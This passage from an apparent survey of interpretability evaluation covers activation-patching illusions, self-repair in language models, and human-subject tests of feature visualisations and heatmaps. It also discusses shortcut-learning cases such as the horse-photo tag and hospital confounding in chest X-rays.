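Makelov and colleagues show that such a patch can change the answer through a path the model does not normally use. For example, a component might have two activations. The first differs between the prompts, but no later layer uses it. The second would affect the answer, but it is zero for both prompts, so the Eiffel Tower prompt gives (1, 0) and the Colosseum prompt gives (−1, 0). Copying the first number, the second number or both from one run to the other does not affect the answer.

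Now patch along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference between the two projections is $\sqrt{2}$, so the Colosseum's activation becomes

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The second activation is now 1, a value it had in neither normal run. If later layers add six times this value to the Paris-minus-Rome score, the score rises from −4 to 2 and the model answers "Paris". The patch has activated a dormant direction by using a difference in a disconnected direction.

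Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used unfinished sentences, such as one in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use it to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

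The team used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer as intended. They applied the method to that MLP and to the residual stream just after it, which carries the output of all earlier layers. In the table, a reduction above 100 per cent means the patch reversed the model's average preference for the correct name.

| What was patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
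|---|---|---|
| MLP, direction found by the search | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, direction found by the search | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, as in the diagonal example, most of the effect disappears when the team removes the disconnected part or copies the whole activation. The direction in the residual stream keeps its effect. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, so there the team removed the part that three important later heads do not read. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction with a stronger effect than the original one. Finding such a direction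 is therefore not evidence that the MLP had learned anything about names.

A larger model, GPT-2 XL, showed the same pattern for facts. Patching a single MLP direction could make it output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, but patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. Makelov and colleagues think this explains why methods for editing a fact can succeed even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

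### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the label. They regard these directions as facts about how the network represents information. Their main argument uses a toy network from the original paper, which computes three hidden values from an input $x$ and returns $x$:

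$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Patching $h_3$ from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ gives an output of 5. Patching the diagonal of $h_1$ and $h_2$, which turns the hidden values into (3, 2, 1), also gives 5. Makelov and colleagues call $h_3$ the real path and the diagonal an illusion. Wu and colleagues split the direction of $h_3$ into a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that does not. Patching with the first part alone gives only 1.8, so this test would reject the real path too.

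The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the readable part at its length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives 5 for both $h_3$ and the diagonal. Without rescaling, $h_3$ keeps 20 per cent of its effect and the diagonal 40 per cent. Either way, the test cannot identify the real path in this network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden coordinates swaps the two roles. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

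Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. They think the search seems to have failed, because the direction it found changes only 4.2 per cent of answers in a model that gets 91.6 per cent right. A large reduction in preference can also be unimportant. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share one signal, so three shifts of this size together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object that the experiment on facts trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so each direction may have learned only to return the other fact's answer.

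The two teams' measurements hardly differ. Wu and colleagues' own search changed about 70 per cent of answers in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. Someone who only wants to control the model may not care whether a patch works through a path the model normally uses. But this matters a great deal for explaining an unmodified run, and there the MLP result would be misleading. Patching the whole component as well takes little extra work and can reveal the problem.

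### When later layers compensate

Patching or ablating a component can also leave the output unchanged even when the component was active and useful. Wu and colleagues found that patching a direction in the combined output of the layer-8 attention heads changed about 48 per cent of answers. Patching a direction in any single head changed none, so testing the heads one at a time would have missed their contribution.

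McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later layers can partly compensate for an ablated layer. They ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model in turn, on 1,209 factual prompts. After they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred word, lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

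The researchers could see this because they measured two quantities. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the final score. Its total effect is how much the score changes after an ablation, once all later layers have responded. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two changes:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

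If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the score rose after an ablation. Ablations are therefore still informative, but researchers cannot correct the results by assuming a fixed percentage of repair.

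Some of the repair, possibly 30 per cent, needs no backup component. Before the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5, and the amplification is 2 per cent. The score changes by

$$0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$$

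which hides more than half of the head's contribution. Setting a head to zero can change the size of the stream more than replacing its output with a value from another prompt, so the type of ablation also affects the result.

A small total effect is weak evidence that a component has no role. Measuring its direct effect, or ablating it together with the components that might replace it, is a stronger test.

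### Testing SHAP scores for SAE features

Interventions can also test attribution scores. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested scores for the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in GPT-2 Small. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict from the SAE features whether a sentence from a film review is positive. They used SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient times input to score each feature's contribution to the probe's prediction. They then changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured how strongly it predicted "wonderful" over "awful".

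When the probe was itself a small neural network, the three methods' rankings agreed fairly well (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80), but they matched the size of the measured effects much less closely (correlations of at most 0.28). The methods also did not reliably indicate whether increasing a feature would shift GPT-2's output towards "wonderful" or "awful". Agreement between the methods was therefore poor evidence that they were faithful.

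The team also edited sentences so that they knew the source of the change. They added a positive or negative clause to some neutral sentences and deleted the only emotional word from others. They then measured how often SHAP ranked a feature whose activation had changed above one whose activation had not. It did so 79 per cent of the time after insertions but only 52 per cent after removals, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. SHAP's scores also correlated more strongly with the effects of ablating individual features after insertions (0.54) than after removals (0.25).

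Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect. But the edits also differ in size, because the insertions added a whole clause and the removals took out one word. A fair comparison would add and remove the same words. The SHAP scores also describe the probe, while the interventions test GPT-2, so some of the mismatch may come from the probe relying on features that GPT-2 does not use for this choice. The study shows that SHAP scores for SAE features need checking, but it covers only one small model, one layer and one task, so it cannot show how often they fail elsewhere.

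## Experiments on whether people understand more

Most of the tests so far compare an explanation with the network and don't involve people. But an explanation is supposed to teach people something, and researchers can measure whether it does. Asking participants whether a heatmap helped would only measure its plausibility. A stricter test is to ask them to predict what the network will do, since someone who understands a model should be able to do this.

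The toy classifier bases its score for "cow" on the grass alone. People who understand this will predict that it labels an empty meadow "cow" but not a cow on a beach. But anyone who thinks it recognises cows will get both predictions wrong, even if they found its heatmaps convincing.

### Choosing the image that activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to single units of Inception-V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine synthetic images that activate a channel as strongly as possible and nine that activate it as weakly as possible. They then tried to pick which of two photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, activates it strongly. In other trials, the reference images were also photographs.

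The ten people in the first experiment were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs, which the team had intended only as a simple baseline. Without reference images, they were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Their correct answers were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photographs, and participants who knew convolutional networks did no better than the others. Photographs worked better even for units that other researchers had singled out as easy to interpret.

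People therefore learn something about a unit from synthetic images, but the task favours photographs. The reference photographs come from the same collection as the two that participants choose between, so people can match one dog with another without knowing what about dogs activates the unit. The task also uses only the extremes of the unit's range, so it does not test whether people can predict intermediate responses.

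### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

Supporters of feature visualisation expect synthetic images to isolate the cause of a unit's activation better than photographs do. Photographs of dog faces nearly always include dog eyes, so they do not show whether the unit responds to the face or the eyes, whereas a synthetic image might show only an eye. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a different square in each. In one copy they covered the square that lowers the activation most when hidden, and in the other the square that lowers it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activates the unit more. Someone who knows that the unit responds to eyes would choose the copy with the eyes visible.

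Fifty crowd workers did the task without reference images and were right 60 per cent of the time. Four other groups of fifty saw synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. All four scored between 66 and 68 per cent. Two of the researchers did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores.

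Some simple rules that ignore the unit do almost as well. Choosing the copy that shows more of the main object scores 63 per cent, as does choosing the copy whose square hides the plainer area. With synthetic images, participants scored only a few points higher than these rules, and the images had no clear advantage over photographs. However, the task itself limits scores, because a square of fixed size may cover only part of the relevant feature. Participants tended to do better when the two squares differed more in their effect.

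In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) tested a newer kind of synthetic image. Their method fixes the balance of coarse and fine detail at its average for natural photographs and adjusts only how the patterns line up. They gave the covered-patch task to 174 people, using two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Participants who saw the new images did significantly better than those who saw images made with the older method. Results with the older images did not differ significantly from results with no images. The transformer was the hardest of the three networks to predict.

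However, all the units in this experiment came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a named class. Participants who recognise a shark in an image can guess the class and rely on what they already know about sharks. They cannot do this for a unit in the middle of a network, which has no named class.

### Right answers by elimination

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the task of choosing between two photographs to compare nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units. For every network, photographs helped people more than synthetic images did, and scores with photographs were around 80 per cent. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Scores dropped sharply when the two photographs came from less extreme parts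 of a unit's range, so the 80 per cent figure describes the easiest version of the task.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed that people can find the answer more often than chance without knowing what activates the unit. They repeated the task for two of the nine networks, keeping the weakly activating reference images but replacing the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. If the weakly activating images show corn, for example, and one of the two photographs does too, the other is probably the answer. Guessing would give a score of 50 per cent, but participants scored 60.0 per cent for the convolutional network ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

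In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 per cent. ResNet-50's score is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32's is 26 or 27 points above its own, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses.

This depends on subtraction being the right correction. Suppose that participants know the answer in a share $k$ of the trials and do only as well as the baseline $b$ in the rest. Their accuracy is then $k + (1-k)\,b$, which gives

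$$k = \frac{\text{accuracy} - b}{1 - b}$$

The ratio is 0.23/0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.264/0.464 for ViT-B/32, about 57 per cent in both cases, which makes the two networks equally interpretable. The control experiment is good evidence against the old ranking but weak evidence for reversing it.

Elimination may also have inflated the scores in Borowski and colleagues' experiments, but it cannot fully explain the advantage of photographs. When participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, they still scored 73 per cent with a photograph and 65 per cent with a synthetic image.

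### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. They used features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units, and chose the features that contributed most to classifying 559 ImageNet photographs. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine top-activating photographs, and heatmaps of where the feature was active in them.

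In the first task, participants clicked on the spot in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The score depends on a heatmap that the participants did not see. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with a value below the average. Then

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\; p/p_\mu & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[4pt] 0.5 + 0.5\;\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

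A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5. If 60 per cent of the pixels are below average, a click on a pixel with a higher value than 90 per cent of the others scores $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3/0.4 = 0.875$.

In the second task, participants described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used CLIP, which compares text with images, to measure how well each description matched the photographs. Descriptions of unrelated features score about 0.19, and the best ones reach about 0.35. The researchers also measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

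The team analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants on six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which serve as a starting point for many applications. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP on images paired with text.

| Measure | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
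|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing (score × 100) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Match of description | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement between people | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, which is similar in size to the four foundation models, beat all of them on pointing, matching and agreement. Its lead on pointing is less certain, because the scoring takes one attribution method's heatmaps as the truth. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against a different method's heatmaps, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from about 6 points to about 1.

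People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they had understood a feature. It correlated only weakly with how well their descriptions matched the photographs (0.34) and with how much they agreed with each other (0.30). Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which came last in pointing and agreement and second to last in matching.

The team found no significant correlation between these scores and how well the models classify or segment images. But with only six models, the study could have missed even a strong relationship. For example, the correlation between matching and segmentation was −0.77 and still not significant. Models with more local features did tend to score higher. When a feature is active in one small area, such as an animal's ear, people can point to that area and name it, but when the activity covers half the picture, they have to guess what the feature responds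 to.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

People can also try to predict a network's final decision. The best-known example is in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier labelled the animal "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

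Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Eight were correct, but the classifier labelled one husky in snow as a wolf and one wolf without snow as a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME explanations for the same ten pictures, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

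This experiment had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow just by looking again. The rule was also unusually easy to spot, since the explanation only had to direct attention to the background.

Ribeiro and colleagues also succeeded with text. Two classifiers sorted documents as Christian or atheist. The first was 94.0 per cent accurate on its own test set but only 57.3 per cent accurate on new web pages, because it relied on clues such as names in message headers. The second, trained without many of these clues, scored 88.6 per cent on the test set and 69.0 per cent on the web pages. Crowd workers saw the most important words for a few documents and judged which classifier would work better in the real world. They were good at picking the second, even though the first had the higher test accuracy. A highlighted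 word is easier to interpret than a highlighted patch of a photograph, because the reader can see at once what the classifier has picked up.

### The Utility score

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, returned to huskies and wolves with a stricter design. They recruited 1,150 people for three tasks, and about 240 per task passed the quality checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five new images shown with the network's predictions and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven more images. These test images had no heatmaps, because a heatmap could give away the answer and let people predict it without understanding the network.

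One group saw the predictions without heatmaps. The Utility score after $K$ examples compares the two groups:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\text{accuracy after } K \text{ examples with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after } K \text{ examples without}}$$

On huskies and wolves, people who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps were right in 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 per cent of cases, compared with 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9 per cent for those who had not. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34. The overall Utility score, which summarises them as an area under a curve, is 1.34, where 1 means that the heatmaps made no difference.

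The second task was to predict how a network sorts leaves into two plant families with similar leaf outlines. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which ResNet-50 often confuses. In the husky and fox tasks, the network misclassified half of the images, so people who just named the animal would predict its answers badly. A control group saw maps of the parts of each picture that tend to catch the eye. These maps do not depend on the network.

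| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with huskies and wolves. For leaves, the gains were smaller, and only the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were significantly better than no heatmap. No method helped with foxes. The best method therefore depends on the task, and Grad-CAM ranked first on one task and last on another.

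Colin and colleagues explain the differences by the fact that a heatmap shows where the network found its evidence but not what the evidence was. The location is enough for huskies and wolves, because people can see whether the highlighted background is snow or grass, but a highlight on a fox's ears is not enough. The team measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked and found that heatmaps were less useful the more alike these regions were.

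The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three tasks that also differ in other ways. The husky classifier followed a rule that can be stated in one sentence. ResNet-50's mistakes about foxes may not follow any rule that people could learn from 15 examples, even if the heatmaps showed exactly what the model used.

### Faithfulness scores did not predict usefulness

Colin and colleagues also compared the Utility scores with deletion test scores and found a weak, possibly negative relationship. In the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful.

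Faithfulness may still matter to users. Deletion scores depend heavily on what replaces the missing pixels, so they may have ranked the methods badly. The heatmaps also look different. Grad-CAM produces a few smooth blobs, while gradient maps consist of thousands of scattered dots, and for huskies and wolves the simpler maps tended to be more useful. A more accurate heatmap can therefore be less useful overall if it is too hard to read.

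### Heatmaps and similar photographs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave 320 participants the more practical task of deciding whether a network's label for an image was correct. All participants saw the label and the network's confidence. Most also saw one other aid, which was a heatmap from Grad-CAM or extremal perturbation (a method that searches for the pixels most important to the class score), a map of the most conspicuous object from a program that did not use the classifier, or the three most similar training photographs of the predicted class. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

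| Aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Conspicuous object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Two thirds of these images had wrong labels, and half of those were adversarial, meaning that tiny changes to the pixels had caused the network to mislabel them. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the unaltered images to match the usual mix of easy and hard cases, heatmaps appeared more helpful. On ImageNet, a simple rule that accepted every label whose confidence was above a fixed threshold was right 80.8 per cent of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8 per cent, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.8 per cent. But the map of the conspicuous object also helped, so at least some of the benefit seems to come from drawing attention to the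 object rather than from showing how the classifier works.

On ordinary dog photographs, people shown heatmaps did worse than the confidence rule. Only those shown similar photographs did better than the rule (82.9 against 81.1 per cent). On the adversarial dog images, both heatmaps and similar photographs tended to make people accept wrong labels. A heatmap usually marked a large part of the dog's body, and the similar photographs often showed a breed that a layperson could not tell from the right one.

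This experiment measures how well people check the network's labels, which they can do without knowing anything about the network. If the network calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, photographs of lorikeets help people see the mistake, because lorikeets have a different pattern of colours. Similar photographs may therefore make a label easier to check without explaining it any better. They also seemed to help experts more than Grad-CAM did, although only 11 took part. The six with similar photographs were right 76.7 per cent of the time, and the five with Grad-CAM 68.0 per cent.

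Nguyen and colleagues then looked at three common scores that measure how much a heatmap overlaps with a box that people have drawn around the object. These scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, and none had a correlation above 0.22 with participants' accuracy.

### Ratings of trust and satisfaction

Many studies with people do not test predictions. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from three networks. The first had ordinary training, the second had adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small malicious changes to an image, and the third had adversarial training with an extra step that smooths its internal activations. The students rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave them enough information to understand the decision and whether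 it made them trust the classification. The table also gives each network's accuracy and its faithfulness score in the ROAD removal test on the two datasets used in the student study.

| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Faithfulness, clothing pictures | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
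| Faithfulness, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy, clothing pictures | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

Trust rose by more than a point, although the faithfulness scores hardly changed and the networks made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images. The adversarially trained networks do resist malicious changes much better, but the students could not have seen this in the maps. Their comments suggest that they judged the maps by appearance. They called the ordinary maps too noisy and liked the smoothed ones because those matched the object better.

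Bhusal and colleagues used ratings to measure how people perceive the maps, and found that people prefer the smoother ones. But a person could give a map 5 out of 5 and still be unable to predict any of the network's decisions. Ratings can also fail to reveal an important flaw, as happened with most explanations in the study of planted spurious signals.

### Correct explanations that people cannot read

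People may fail to predict a network's decisions because an explanation is unfaithful or because they cannot use it. A complete list of the network's weights, for example, would be perfectly faithful, but no one could use it. Heatmaps can have the same problem to a lesser degree. An experiment with a real network cannot easily separate the two causes, because nobody knows exactly how faithful the heatmaps are.

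Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by inventing the classifier. Participants saw a jagged curve that contained either an added peak (class A) or an added valley (class B), hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. For some participants, a heatmap marked exactly the part of the curve that determined the class. For others, the researchers moved the heatmap sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it covered that part. The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more, with heatmaps but without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

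| Heatmap in the right place | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 per cent than at 100, but the difference between 85 and 100 per cent was too uncertain to interpret. Large errors in a heatmap therefore harm people's understanding. This is consistent with the earlier failure to find a link between faithfulness and usefulness if the methods compared there differed too little in faithfulness or the deletion test measured it badly.

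Even with perfect heatmaps, many participants scored close to chance while others did very well. The random ups and downs can hide the peak or valley, so nobody could be expected to get every curve right, but this does not explain why only some people learned the rule. As with the foxes, the heatmap showed participants where to look, but they had to work out for themselves what to look for. Most participants were crowd workers with about ten minutes of experience. Specialists who use a tool every day, such as clinicians, might learn to read it better.

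Some participants predicted the classes accurately but named the wrong pattern. Participants' ratings of the explanations, including how well they felt they understood the AI, correlated with their accuracy only when the heatmaps were completely correct. People shown a partly wrong heatmap therefore could not tell from their sense of understanding that they had misunderstood.

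## Cases from medical imaging and image classification

Much of the reputation of heatmaps comes from cases where they helped people find flaws that nobody had planted. In these cases, someone noticed an odd highlight, then ran an experiment to test whether the highlighted feature affected the network's decision.

### The tag on the horse photographs

For years, researchers compared image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers on this collection: a deep network pretrained on ImageNet, and a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of program that summarises small patterns of brightness and passes the summary to a linear model. The two scored almost the same on horses, 81.6 and 80.5 out of 100. Horses were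 also one of the older classifier's best classes, so its score gave no reason for suspicion.

The team drew heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. The older classifier's heatmaps often highlighted the bottom left corner, where some photographs had a small tag naming their source. About a fifth of the horse photographs came from the same online collection and so had this tag, which nobody had noticed for almost a decade.

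A highlighted tag is weak evidence that a network relies on it, since heatmaps also highlighted planted hospital tags in networks that did not rely on them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore cut the tag out of a horse picture. The older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier detected a horse. These are single examples, but the team also compared all the tagged horse photographs with the untagged ones. The older classifier recognised the horse in a much larger share of the tagged photographs, while the deep network showed little difference.

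The evidence is weaker for another feature, the hurdles in photographs of jumping horses. Both classifiers did well on these photographs. The heatmaps highlighted the hurdles for the older classifier and the horses for the deep network. The team concluded from the heatmaps that only the older classifier used the hurdles, but did not confirm this with an edited photograph.

### Grouping heatmaps by computer

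If a flaw affects a fifth of the images, a person who looks at ten randomly chosen heatmaps has an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one affected image. If it affects only 1 per cent, the chance is about 10 per cent. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps of a whole class into groups.

The program shrinks every heatmap to 20 by 20 cells and links it to the few heatmaps most similar to it. Let $W_{ij}$ be 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with each heatmap's number of links. The program then computes the eigenvalues of a scaled version of

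$$L = D - W$$

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. If four heatmaps are linked only in two separate pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros correspond to the two groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so researchers look for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump.

SpRAy found four groups among the older classifier's heatmaps of the horse images in the test set. In one group, the heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider, and in another, hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. A person still had to look at each group to recognise what its heatmaps had in common.

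SpRAy also exposed a flaw in the deep network that the team had missed when inspecting heatmaps of all 20 classes by eye. The network needed square images, so the software filled the empty strips at the edges by repeating the border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips, which one group of heatmaps highlighted. When the team tried other ways of making the images square, random noise in the strips lowered the aeroplane score most, while sky-blue strips lowered it much less. In photographs without aeroplanes, plain strips of a suitable colour raised the score. The network had therefore learned to treat plain borders as evidence of an aeroplane, although it relied mainly on the aeroplane itself.

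### Pneumonia and the choice of hospital

In medicine, a similar shortcut could lead to wrong diagnoses. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai, but only 1.2 per cent from the NIH and 1.0 per cent from Indiana.

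The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both sources combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone.

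The combined score was higher because knowing the hospital was already a great help. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. If $a$ is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and $b$ the share of other images that come from the NIH, its score is

$$\text{AUC} = ab + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(1-b) + (1-a)b\big] = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

The hospitals' pneumonia rates imply that $a$ is about 0.92 and $b$ about 0.80 in the test set, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program.

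Researchers trained a network to identify the hospital an image came from. It was right for more than 99.9 per cent of images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. However, the researchers had adjusted these heatmaps to show only the most influential regions. In a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty. Someone who saw only the heatmaps might cover the token and wrongly believe that the network could no longer identify the hospital.

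The heatmaps also came from the network that recognised hospitals, so they could not show what the pneumonia network used. An experiment provided better evidence. The researchers chose 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied the pneumonia rate at each, while keeping the overall rate at 5 per cent.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
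| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more the two hospitals differed, the better the network did on their images, while its scores on images from Indiana tended to fall. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, but the gains at the other two hospitals are hard to explain unless the network used which hospital an image came from as a clue.

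### Swapping markers on COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained networks on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. A network could then tell the two groups apart by differences between the sources instead of signs of disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reconstructed such networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). They used 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

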